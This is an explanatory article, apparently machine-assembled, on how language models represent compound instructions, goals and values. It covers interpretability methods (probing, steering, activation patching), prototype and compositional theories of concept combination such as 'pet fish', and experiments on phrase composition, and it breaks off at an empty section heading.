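# How language models represent compound descriptions of goals, constraints and values

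## What a compound description is and where a model holds it

A compound description is a phrase or instruction whose meaning depends on several parts and on how those parts combine. It can be as short as "a fair refund" or as long as a page of rules for a customer-service assistant. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn the text of such descriptions into long lists of numbers, and what they write next depends on those numbers. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, studies how the numbers represent goals, constraints and values.

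This question now matters in practice because people specify much of what AI systems should do in ordinary sentences. A company writes a paragraph of instructions for its support assistant, or a developer writes down principles and trains a model on them. Both want to know how the model interpreted the words, but its output is weak evidence. A model may write a letter that never mentions a lawsuit because it registered a ban on the subject, or because it would not have mentioned the lawsuit anyway, and the difference will show only when a customer asks about the case. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to training, since developers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. Examining a model's internals can reveal some of what it learned, although a model that represents a goal does not necessarily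 pursue it.

### One instruction, several demands

Suppose a user gives a letter-writing assistant this instruction:

> Offer the older customer a fair refund and the younger one an apology, keep the letter under 100 words, and do not mention the lawsuit.

A reader has to work out several things before writing the letter. "Fair" describes a refund here, so it means in proportion to what the customer paid and what went wrong, not what it means in "fair weather" or "fair hair". The refund must go to the older customer and the apology to the younger, but "offer" and "customer" appear only once, so the reader has to supply them again. The 100-word limit applies to the whole letter, so the reader has to keep track of it while writing. The ban on the lawsuit is awkward because it names the thing the letter must leave out. The reader also has to infer an aim that the instruction never states, presumably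 to settle a complaint without creating legal trouble. A reader who understands that aim will also avoid "the matter now before the court", even though the phrase contains no forbidden word.

### From words to activations

A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. The list at one token and one layer is called an *activation*. Qwen3.5 9B, an open model from 2026, is about the size that interpretability researchers often use. According to its developer, Qwen, it has a vocabulary of 248,320 entries and 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. The instruction about the refund is roughly thirty tokens long, so the layers produce close to four million numbers when the model reads it.

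Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token to another. The other part, a small network known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the list it receives; each adds its own output to it:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

An activation is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, and this running total is the token's *residual stream*. This account comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which developed it on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel, in which what one layer writes stays available to every later layer unless some layer deletes it.

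In the phrase "a fair refund", the word "fair" enters the first layer with the same embedding it would have in a sentence about the weather. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at "fair" can at most reflect a prediction that "refund" will follow. The model can combine the two words only at "refund" or later. At "refund", each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel) computes a query from the activation there and compares it with a key from every token up to that point, which produces weights that add up to one. If "fair" receives a weight of 0.8, then four fifths of what the head adds at "refund" comes from "fair". The MLP transforms the mixture, and the next layer repeats the process. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a score for every vocabulary entry and uses these scores to pick the next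 token.

Information from the rest of the instruction has to move across more tokens. When the model is about to write the sixtieth word of the letter, the ban on the lawsuit is dozens of tokens back, and it can influence that word only if some layer has carried it forward. In Qwen3.5 9B, only one layer in four does this with full attention. The others use Gated DeltaNet, which needs less compute and keeps a running summary of the text instead of consulting each earlier token.

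A model thus holds a compound description in more than one place. Pieces of it may be at the words that expressed them, merged versions at later words, and traces in the letter as the model writes it. An experiment that looks at one token and one layer can miss a description that the model holds elsewhere.

### Concepts as directions

Nobody can read 4,096 numbers one at a time, and single positions in a model's internal lists often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns across the whole list. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and that an activation *x* is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

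x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Each *v* is the direction for one concept and stays fixed for a given model and layer, while each *a* is a coefficient that depends on the text. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) separate the formula's claim that adding vectors represents a combination of concepts from its claim that the size of a vector represents how intensely its concept is present.

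A toy case with three numbers in place of 4,096 shows how to read a coefficient. Let the direction for "refund" be v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "fair" be v₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), both of length one. An activation with strength 2 on "refund" and 3 on "fair" is

x = 2v₁ + 3v₂ = (2, 1.8, 2.4).

The strength of "fair" can be recovered with the dot product of x and v₂, which multiplies them position by position and adds up the results: 2 × 0 + 1.8 × 0.6 + 2.4 × 0.8 = 3. The answer is exact because the two directions are at right angles. When directions overlap, the result for one concept includes some of the other's strength.

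Researchers disagree about how closely real models follow the formula. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept has such a direction, is false. Researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside two open models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version is that some concepts have such a direction. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, object that almost no result could refute the weak version, because any counterexample can be dismissed as a concept it doesn't cover. They ask researchers to state the model, layer, concept and data for every claim.

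A case in their survey shows why this matters. Nanda and colleagues looked for the state of the board inside a small model that had learned the game of Othello from lists of moves. Linear classifiers trained to read off whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the classifiers instead read off whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The model did represent the stones linearly, but by whose they were rather than by colour. Similarly, a model given a refund instruction may well have no clear direction for "fair" but a very clear one for "amount matches the loss", which a search for fairness could miss. The choice of layer matters too. Experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers, while the mathematical arguments for expecting directions apply to the last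 layer. Lee and colleagues count this mismatch as an open problem.

A plain sum of concepts does not record how a compound description combines them. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that the concepts 2, 1 and 7 have the same sum whether the sequence was 2, 1, 7 or 2, 7, 1. By the same reasoning, "older", "younger", "refund" and "apology" have the same sum whichever customer gets the refund. A model that writes the letter correctly must hold more than the sum. It could have directions for whole combinations, such as "older customer receives refund", but the number of combinations soon becomes enormous. It could also mark each item with its role in some systematic way.

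### Probing, steering and patching

Researchers test ideas about activations mainly by reading, pushing or swapping the activations. These methods answer different questions, and published work does not always distinguish between the answers. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as going further than the evidence supported. They attributed this more to loose vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

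A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. To test whether a model represents the ban on discussing the lawsuit, a researcher could write several hundred instructions, half of which forbid a topic and half of which only mention it, and record the activation at the last token of each. The probe learns a weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for bans and low for mentions. If it then classifies new instructions correctly, the activations contain information about the ban that a weighted sum can extract.

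A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, so a high score needs a check. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual one, a control task in which the researcher gives words random labels. If the probe learns the random labels just as easily, its score on the real labels provides very little evidence about the concept.

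A good probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, with a probe for whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions. They ranked the items in two ways, by how closely each lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to it. Only 12 of the top 100 items appeared on both lists. Removing items that were on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Removing the same number of items that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random items flipped 1 per cent. When the researchers chose the items on one half of the data and measured the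 effect on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only items narrowed to 12 against 8.5 per cent, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

A model can also use information that a probe decodes poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, some middle-layer activations influenced the predicted count even though a probe could read the count from them only poorly. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

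A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to push its output towards some property. Researchers often compute it by taking the average activation over texts that have the property and subtracting the average over texts that lack it. If adding more of a "fairness" vector makes the model offer larger refunds, the vector gives some control over refunds. Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding that the model has a fairness variable that it normally uses. The vector may mix several concepts, and the push may exploit a shortcut that the model would not take by itself. Other vectors may also work equally well. For example, a generosity vector would have the same effect on refunds.

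The design of the network also does not guarantee that steering will work. John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that although layers add their outputs to the residual stream, each later layer computes its output non-linearly from the altered activation. Adding a vector therefore changes all the later additions as well. Steering often works to some extent regardless, but this needs to be tested in each case.

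**Activation patching** replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In a simple example from *PatchLens* (2026), the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads the model to "Paris", and the target prompt "The Colosseum is in" leads it to "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one token and one layer with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carries enough of the difference between the prompts to affect the answer. With the refund letter, a researcher could run one instruction with "a fair refund" and another with "a full refund", and look for the token and layer where a swap changes the amount offered.

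A successful patch shows that the activation is sufficient to shift the output on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues note that it does not show the activation is necessary, since the model may have other ways to reach the same answer. Patching one site at a time can also miss how sites interact, which matters for descriptions with several parts. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that an explanation can fit every single-site measurement and still wrongly predict what happens when two sites change together. The paper calculates that single-site patching cannot detect 30 per cent of the dimensions along which candidate explanations may differ when two sites are involved, and 71.4 per cent when five are. These figures apply to idealised connections and to mechanisms that a cubic formula can describe. In the cases the paper tested, single-site patching was never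 completely unable to detect such differences. Patching sites in pairs is the obvious remedy, but it takes far more computation, since thirty tokens and 32 layers make 960 single sites and about 460,000 pairs.

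## Two theories of how concepts combine

Two theories that philosophers and psychologists debated long before language models existed might also describe how a model combines "fair" with "refund". According to the compositional theory, each word has a fixed meaning, and grammar determines how the meanings fit together. According to the prototype theory, people understand "refund" through a summary of what refunds are typically like, and they need a new summary to understand "fair refund". Much of the debate has centered on a few difficult examples, most famously "pet fish".

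### The case for constituents

Hampton and Jönsson (2012), in *Typicality and Compositionality*, give the usual definition of compositionality, which is that the meanings of the parts and the way they combine completely determine the meaning of the whole. This rules out any contribution from the reader's background knowledge, such as what they know about refunds.

Two features of language support this principle. Language is productive, meaning that a finite vocabulary yields an unlimited number of phrases, and people understand most of them at first sight. It is also systematic, meaning that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and anyone who can follow the refund instruction could follow one that gave the apology to the older customer instead. Both features are easy to explain if words keep their meanings from one phrase to another.

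In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used these observations to argue against connectionism, the programme of modelling thought with neural networks. They held that thoughts need constituents, parts that literally occur inside the whole thought and contribute the same thing to each thought they appear in. For example, "Mary went to the store" follows from "John went to the store and Mary went to the store". If the conclusion is a part of the premise, a system can draw the inference from the form of the sentence, whatever the sentence is about. A network with one node for the whole premise and another for the conclusion has to learn the link between them from statistics.

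They also considered whether a set of features could replace constituents. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" as the set {John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient}. To add "Bill hates Sally", it adds three more features. But "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" produces the same six features, because nothing in the set records whether Mary is the one loved or the one hated. A plain sum of concepts fails on the refund instruction for the same reason. More specific features would distinguish the two cases, but a network would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences.

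Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could implement a system of structured symbols, but they thought such a network would be a way of building the classical theory, not a rival to it. *Systematicity redux* describes the result as a dilemma for connectionism, which either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought. In one attempt to escape this dilemma, Paul Smolensky proposed tensor products, which multiply a vector for each item by a vector for its role.

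### The case for prototypes

Prototype theory began in the 1970s, when the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. Robins, for example, are more typical birds than penguins. Definitions do not explain this difference. Typicality also predicts how quickly people classify an item and how readily they generalise from it to the rest of the category.

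Hampton and Jönsson describe a prototype as a structured set of properties that members of a category typically share and that distinguish them from other things. No single property has to be present. The prototype of a fair refund might include an amount that matches the loss, prompt payment and no conditions. A voucher for most of the price would then be a poor example, but perhaps still an example. On this view, people place an item in a category when it is similar enough to the prototype.

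Typicality differs from membership in a category. An ostrich is undoubtedly a bird, though an atypical one, but it is unclear whether a carpet is furniture. Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, mentions a case in which the English Bridge Union went to court because Sport England refused to recognise bridge as a sport. The lawyers argued over features, such as how much physical activity bridge involves compared with rifle shooting. People disputing whether a refund was fair would probably argue over features too.

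### The pet fish problem

If concepts are prototypes, it should be possible to work out the typicality of a pet fish from "pet" and "fish". An early proposal borrowed a rule from fuzzy set theory, in which things belong to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. The degree to which something belongs to both of two sets is the smaller of its two degrees:

m(A and B) = min(m(A), m(B))

In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith objected that this rule gives the wrong answer for pet fish. Coecke and Lewis (2015), in *A Compositional Explanation of the 'Pet Fish' Phenomenon*, illustrate the objection with made-up values. In their example, a goldfish scores 0.5 as a pet, because people cannot stroke it, and 0.5 as a fish, because it is unlike cod or trout. The rule gives min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5 for "pet fish", but a goldfish is an excellent pet fish and should score about 0.9. Multiplying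 the scores gives 0.25, which is even further from 0.9.

Another of their examples rules out every formula of this kind. It uses a shape halfway between a circle and a square that is an equally good example of each. The shape is a much better example of a "round square" than of a "round circle". But a formula that uses only the scores must give the same result for both phrases, because the score for "round" is the same in each and the scores for "circle" and "square" are equal. The difference between the phrases depends on the content of the concepts, which the scores don't include.

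These examples rested on intuition, so Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*, collected ratings. Three groups of twenty people saw pictures of objects and rated them on a ten-point scale as examples of an adjective, a noun or the two together. For objects like a brown apple, where the adjective counts against the noun, the average rating was 6.93 for the adjective, 3.54 for the noun and 8.52 for the combination. The combination's rating was 4.98 points above the minimum of the other two and was also above their maximum. For objects like a sliced apple, where the adjective is neutral, the combination's rating was only 1.40 points above the minimum.

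Hampton and Jönsson note that later experiments failed to find the effect for the standard example, Osherson and Smith's guppy, although many other combinations do show it.

### Changing the prototype instead of the score

The round square example is a reason to combine the prototypes first and judge the item afterwards. Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988), in *Combining Prototypes*, worked out a way to do this for an adjective and a noun. Their prototype for "apple" lists attributes such as colour, shape and texture. Each attribute has a weight, which measures how well it distinguishes apples from other things, and a number of votes for each possible value. Colour has weight 1, with 25 votes for red and 5 for green. In the representation of a particular red apple, all 30 colour votes are for red.

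The model compares the red apple with the prototype one attribute at a time. It takes the votes they share, subtracts the votes that only one of them has, and multiplies the result by the attribute's weight. For colour, they share 25 red votes, the prototype has 5 green votes that the apple lacks, and the apple has 5 extra red votes. Colour has a weight of 1, so it contributes 1 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 15. Shape and texture add 6.25, for a total of about 21.

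The adjective "red" then moves all 30 colour votes to red and increases the weight of colour, here to 2. Colour now contributes 2 × 30 = 60 and the total rises to about 66, so the apple is a better example of a red apple than of an apple. A brown apple's score rises much more, from −54 as an apple to 66 as a brown apple, which is consistent with the ratings from 1982.

The model also did fairly well on real data. Smith and colleagues built prototypes of fruit and vegetables from properties that sixty students had listed, and compared the model's scores with ratings from thirty others. The correlation averaged about 0.70 over ten concepts and 0.88 for the four vegetable combinations. It was very low for "long fruit", which Smith and colleagues attributed to their choice of fruits, few of which vary much in length.

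In the model, "fair" would select the refund's amount and shift the votes towards "matches the loss". The model assumes that an adjective changes only the attribute it names, which is its weak point. Smith and colleagues themselves discuss evidence that people find small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones, even though "wooden" does not refer to size. "Fair" may well affect other attributes of the refund in the same way, such as how quickly the money arrives or whether the customer has to argue for it.

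James Hampton studied combinations of two nouns in which neither simply modifies the other. He asked 36 people to judge whether each of 43 activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later they judged which were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". They now included 54 per cent of the activities they had called sports but not games, and 25 per cent of those they had called games but not sports. Simple inconsistency cannot explain this, because people rejected only 11 per cent of the activities they had placed in both categories.

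Hampton proposes that people pool the features of both concepts into a composite prototype. Suppose sports have three typical features and games have three others, and an activity needs two of the three to belong to either category. The composite has six features, so a natural threshold is four. An activity with all three sport features and one game feature reaches four and counts as a sport that is also a game, even though it has too few game features to count as a game. Its strong match with sports makes up for its weak match with games. In a later experiment with videos, which Hampton also reports, everyone agreed that a man was smoking and 39 per cent agreed that he was walking, but 70 per cent agreed that he was "smoking and walking", which is almost exactly the average of the two figures.

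Composite prototypes also lose and gain features. Pet birds are not cuddly like other pets and do not fly south in winter like other birds. They live in cages and talk, which is typical of neither pets nor birds. Psychologists call such additions emergent attributes. People seem to get them from memories of actual pet birds, or perhaps by reasoning that a bird outside a cage would not remain a pet for long. For this reason Hampton and Jönsson propose a weaker principle, in which the parts, how they are combined, and general knowledge together determine the meaning of the whole.

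### Keeping membership apart from typicality

The linguists Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee argued in *Prototype theory and compositionality* (1995) that many of the problems came from fuzzy set theory, not from prototypes. They replaced fuzzy logic with supervaluation, which treats a vague word as having many acceptable boundaries and measures the share of them that make a statement true.

Suppose half of the acceptable boundaries for "fair" include a refund of 80 per cent. The refund is then fair to degree 0.5 and not fair to degree 0.5, so the fuzzy minimum rule also makes it "fair and not fair" to degree 0.5. Supervaluation has the advantage of giving this contradiction degree 0, because no single boundary makes the refund both fair and not fair.

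However, these shares measure typicality poorly, and Sassoon (2007), in *The logic of the typicality judgments*, considers this the main problem with the account. A robin and an ostrich are both birds on every acceptable boundary, so both score 1. The shares also cannot produce the pet fish effect, because an item cannot fall under both words on more boundaries than it falls under either one. It helps to keep typicality separate from membership. A goldfish is fully a pet and fully a fish, so it is fully a pet fish, regardless of how typical it is.

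For vague adjectives, Kamp and Partee added recalibration, in which the noun resets the adjective's scale. A striped apple has far fewer stripes than a zebra, but it may be very striped for an apple. A simple formula expresses the idea:

new score = (old score − lowest score among apples) ÷ (highest − lowest)

If apples range from 0 to 0.4 on a general scale of stripedness, an apple at 0.3 moves up to 0.75 on a scale for apples alone. *104 prototypes and compositionality*, an unsigned text posted online in 2008, objects that this is no longer real compositionality. How good an example of fire-engine red a shade is depends on how people paint fire engines, and neither "red" nor "fire engine" contains that fact. The text adds that a reader must already understand how the phrase is put together to know which class of things to use for the new scale.

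Separating typicality from membership accounts well for the goldfish example, but it has trouble with Hampton's finding that people counted non-games as "sports which are games", because his subjects were giving yes-or-no judgments of membership. In another of his studies, people classified borderline items as if they were advising a government agency, which gave them good reason to look for a strict definition. Their decisions still correlated at about 0.95 with ratings of typicality.

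### Vectors and quantum probabilities

Coecke and Lewis set out to show that a fixed rule of composition can produce the pet fish effect if the parts are rich enough. They represent each noun as a list of attribute weights, and build "pet" as a modifier by adding up the lists for dog, cat and goldfish. Multiplying that list by the list for "fish", one attribute at a time, gives "pet fish":

| Attribute | Fish | "Pet" as modifier | Pet fish | Goldfish |
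|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cared for | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Vicious | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Fluffy | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lives in the sea | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives in a house | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

They measure typicality by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way. The goldfish scores 0.73 as a pet, 0.60 as a fish and 0.94 as a pet fish. The multiplication removes "lives in the sea", because none of the three pets lives there.

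The weights are invented, and the result depends on including goldfish among the animals summed to represent "pet". If "pet" is the sum of dog and cat alone, scaliness drops out as well and the goldfish scores only 0.60 as a pet fish, no better than as a fish. The rule is compositional, but the representation of "pet" already included the knowledge that some pets are fish. The same may be true of language models, since they learn words from text that often mentions pet goldfish.

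Some researchers have instead borrowed mathematics from quantum theory. In their models, a concept is a subspace of a vector space, and two concepts combine through a tensor product, which has one dimension for every pair of dimensions from the two original spaces. The combined state can be entangled, meaning that separate descriptions of the parts cannot reproduce it. Coecke and Lewis object that the space grows with every added word, that a compound cannot be compared directly with its parts, and that these models ignore grammar.

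*A probabilistic framework for analysing the compositionality of conceptual combinations* (Bruza, Kitto and colleagues, 2013) uses the same mathematics to test whether a phrase is compositional. In "boxer bat", the boxer may be an athlete or a dog, and the bat may be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The researchers prime one sense of each word, for example by showing "vampire" first, and record how people interpret the phrase. If a single joint probability distribution fits the answers under all the priming conditions, they call the phrase compositional. If the sense primed for "bat" changes how often people read "boxer" as an athlete, no such distribution exists. This tests whether each word keeps its own interpretation when combined with the other, which is a narrower question than whether the words determine the meaning of the whole phrase. The test does not require anything quantum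 to happen in the brain.

### Which objections survive

Fodor and Ernie Lepore rejected the repairs in *The red Herring and the pet fish* (1996), a reply to Kamp and Partee. They argued that prototypes fail to compose even in the most trivial examples. They said that similarity to the prototype of "pet fish" does not vary systematically with similarity to the prototypes of "pet" and "fish". They also pointed to concepts that seem to have no prototype, such as "isn't a cat" or "pink if it's square".

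Hampton and Jönsson accept the first point but deny that it is a serious objection. If people believe that brown cows are dangerous, their prototype of a brown cow will include danger, regardless of what they think of brown things and of cows. A theory that allows for general knowledge predicts this. On "not a cat", they reply that psychologists never claimed that every concept has a prototype, and that even this phrase acquires typical features in a context such as Christmas presents.

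*Why stereotypes don't even make good defaults* (Connolly, Fodor and colleagues, 2007) argues against the assumption that a modified noun inherits the noun's typical features unless the modifier cancels them. In an example that Strößner (2021) takes from the study, people rate "Feathered ravens are black" as less likely to be true than "Ravens are black", although every raven has feathers. Jönsson and Hampton (2012) replicated the effect, but also found that the more likely people think a statement is to be true of the plain noun, the more likely they think it is to be true of the modified one. Modified nouns therefore seem to inherit typical features, but with reduced confidence. Hampton et al. later traced the effect mainly to people's lack of confidence in general statements about unfamiliar things, and concluded that it supports neither theory, so it probably shouldn't be used as evidence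 for either.

The round square example is enough to support the objection to combining scores. But the objection that prototypes cannot combine at all fails, because the selective modification and composite prototype models both predict people's judgments quite well. Prototype theorists have had to give up strict compositionality, because people's ideas of pet birds in cages and of wooden spoons draw on knowledge that the words do not contain. Defenders of the compositional theory can reply that people use such knowledge in later reasoning and that it is not part of the phrase's meaning. This reply is fair for pet birds but less convincing for "sports which are games", where people's judgments of what the phrase applies to break the rule for "and".

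Prototype theorists have no answer of their own to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of the two couples. Hampton and Jönsson point out that rules for combining prototypes yield productivity because they can apply repeatedly, and that the content of "love" helps to explain why "Mary loves ice cream" is easier to understand than "Ice cream loves Mary". But pooling features does not record who receives the refund. The rule that distinguishes the customers has to come from grammar, and prototype theorists can borrow it. The two theories are therefore more compatible than the dispute suggests, because a mind or a model could build structured combinations out of prototypes.

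### What a modifier does to its noun

How much a phrase needs beyond its parts depends partly on the modifier. Linguists commonly sort modifiers by what follows from the phrase.

| Class | What follows from "X is an [adjective] [noun]" | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intersective | X has the property, and X is the noun | black cat |
| Subsective | X is the noun, but has the property only as that kind of thing | skilful surgeon |
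| Privative | X is not the noun | fake gun |
| Non-committal | X may or may not be the noun | alleged thief |

"Fair" is subsective in "fair refund". Suppose a £40 toaster catches fire and burns its owner, and the shop pays the owner £40. The payment is a fair refund but not fair compensation, so the standard of fairness must come from the noun. If "fair" were intersective, the payment would be fair or not whatever the shop called it.

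"Human values" is harder to classify. Human values are values, so the phrase is not privative, but they are not human in the way that a black cat is black. The phrase resembles "apartment dog", an example discussed by Bruza and colleagues, where the reader must infer that the dog lives in an apartment. "Human values" could mean the values that people actually hold, which include revenge and status, or humane values, which probably exclude them. Neither word determines which meaning is intended, so a developer who asks a model to respect human values relies on the model to infer how the two words relate.

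### What each theory predicts about activations

The compositional theory predicts that a word makes a stable contribution to a model's activations. A researcher could record activations for "fair", "refund", "fair refund" and many similar phrases, then fit one rule that computes a phrase's activation from those of its words. The rule should also work on phrases that were not used to fit it. If a description gives one customer a refund and another an apology, exchanging the customers should change which customer is paired with which remedy in the activations, but not the representations of the refund and the apology. Patching in a different adjective should change little besides that adjective's contribution.

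The researcher has to restrict the rule in advance, for instance to addition or to one matrix for each adjective. Bruza and colleagues cite Wlodek Zadrozny's argument that one can always find a function that makes a semantics compositional, even a semantics that assigns meanings to single letters. A flexible enough rule would therefore pass the test on any model. It could also store facts about pet birds in its parameters, which would hide the difference between the theories.

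The prototype theory predicts graded activations, with typical refunds closer to the centre of the category than odd ones, at distances that match people's ratings. Strength on one property should also make up for weakness on another. If a probe for "fair and prompt refund" responds strongly to a payment that arrives within minutes but is too small to be fair, the model is combining the two demands roughly as Hampton's subjects combined sports and games. But a probe trained on judgments like theirs could introduce the averaging itself, so the researcher would also have to check that the model's own decisions follow the same pattern.

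The two theories differ most clearly on when emergent attributes should appear. Bruza and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who read "boiled celery" accessed "green", a property of celery, before "soft", which comes from the combination. A model's layers provide a similar sequence. If world knowledge enters only after composition, probes at "bird" in "pet bird" should find information about pets and birds in earlier layers and about cages only in later ones. If the model uses what it knows to build a prototype of the whole phrase, information about cages should appear as soon as it combines the two words.

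## How the words of a phrase are merged into one representation

A model reading "a fair refund" can combine "fair" and "refund" only at the position of "refund" or later. Both the compositional theory and the prototype theory require this combination, but they differ on what representation it should produce.

### Carrying the first word to the second

The clearest causal account concerns single words that a tokeniser has cut in two. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, normally reads as one token, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". They compared the activation at the second piece, near the end of the network, with the activation for the intact word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "po" and "or", so the model had reassembled the word, but only 0.48 for "err" and "or".

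Both splits end in "or", so the difference between them must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of the second layer's attention at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Across 6,409 such pairs, this moved the final activation 53 per cent of the way towards the successful word. For pairs that share a first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while copying the MLP's output closed 53 per cent. Attention carries information about the first piece to the position of the second, and the MLP combines the two. All twelve models they tested work this way, though some take up to ten layers to do it.

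Ordinary phrases seem to merge less abruptly than split words. When Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention experiment with pairs like "the cat" and "a cat", it closed 6.2 per cent of the gap, against 50.8 per cent for split words on the same measure. But "the" and "a" add very little to a noun, and an adjective like "fair" in "fair refund" adds much more, so the figure for adjectives could be higher.

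Some attention heads link a noun to the modifier before it, such as "lamb" to "friendly" in "friendly lamb". *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that one such head attended mainly to "of" when the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb". The head had been attending to the previous position, which usually holds the modifier, so a model that relied on it alone would fail to link "fair" to "refund" in "a fair sort of refund".

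### When the relation becomes readable

In many phrases, as in "apartment dog", the reader has to supply the relation between the words. A gas lamp burns gas, but a cabin lamp is a lamp in a cabin. *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models* (Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues, 2025) used 300 compounds to find out where models represent this relation. If an activation represents it, the activation for "gas lamp" should be closer to the one for "battery lamp", which has the same relation, than to the one for "cabin lamp". The study measured how well the similarities between activations matched this pattern at each layer and token.

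In Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation stayed below 0.1 at the first noun and reached 0.17 at the second. It peaked at 0.21 in layer 12 of 28, at the word after the compound ("and", "but" or "that"). These low correlations are unsurprising, given how much other information an activation contains.

The correlations were higher when the two nouns appeared in one sentence than when the researchers averaged activations from two separate sentences, which suggests that the models compute the relation by combining the nouns. A second experiment makes this less certain. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict how people had rated 18 possible relations for each of 60 compounds. For GPT-2 and a small DeepSeek model, the probe worked better when the nouns appeared together, but for Phi-1 and Llama 3.2 it worked about as well on nouns from separate sentences. The nouns alone can be enough to guess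 the relation, as with "horse" and "stables", so a probe can find it even if the model hasn't combined them.

### Six formulas

A more direct approach is to look for a composition function, a rule that predicts a phrase's vector from the vectors of its words. For a two-word phrase, it takes *u*, the vector for the first word, and *v*, the vector for the second, and returns a prediction of *w*, the vector for the whole phrase.

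Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, compared six such functions. They tested BERT, an older model, and three newer embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Embedding models turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. The main dataset, LADEC, contains 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore" and "hotdog". The last column gives the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors for the three newer models.

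| Function | Prediction of *w* | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | u + v | 0.77 |
| Weighted addition | αu + βv | 0.77 |
| Multiplication | u ∘ v (position by position) | −0.03 |
| Dilation | (u · u)v + (λ − 1)(u · v)u | 0.77 |
| Ridge regression | Au + Bv + c | 0.87 |
| Small neural network | two hidden layers | 0.80 |

Dilation stretches the second vector along the direction of the first. In ridge regression, A and B are matrices, so each number in the prediction can depend on every number in *u* and *v*. The method fits them by minimizing the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large entries.

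Ridge regression fits best, but addition comes surprisingly close, even though it has nothing to fit. For Mistral's vectors of length 1,024, ridge regression has to fit about 2.1 million numbers in A and B. Multiplication worked for "pet fish" with hand-made attributes but fails completely here, probably because the entries in these vectors don't represent attributes and can be negative.

Addition also did well on 625 adjective-noun phrases and on 10,000 invented compounds such as "zoodough". It scored 0.862 on the invented compounds and 0.854 on the real ones with Mistral's model. Nagar and colleagues infer that compositionality comes from the architecture and not from the training data, but this does not follow, because the models had learned "zoo" and "dough" in training. A comparison with untrained networks would test the claim better.

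Other work also finds that adding vectors largely works, with exceptions. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) rebuilt sentence vectors by adding vectors for the concepts in them, but found consistent failures in every kind of model tested. For words split into pieces, *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding the pieces' separate vectors works in Aya and Gemma 2, whereas Llama has to process the pieces in the same context first.

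### "House dog" and "dog house"

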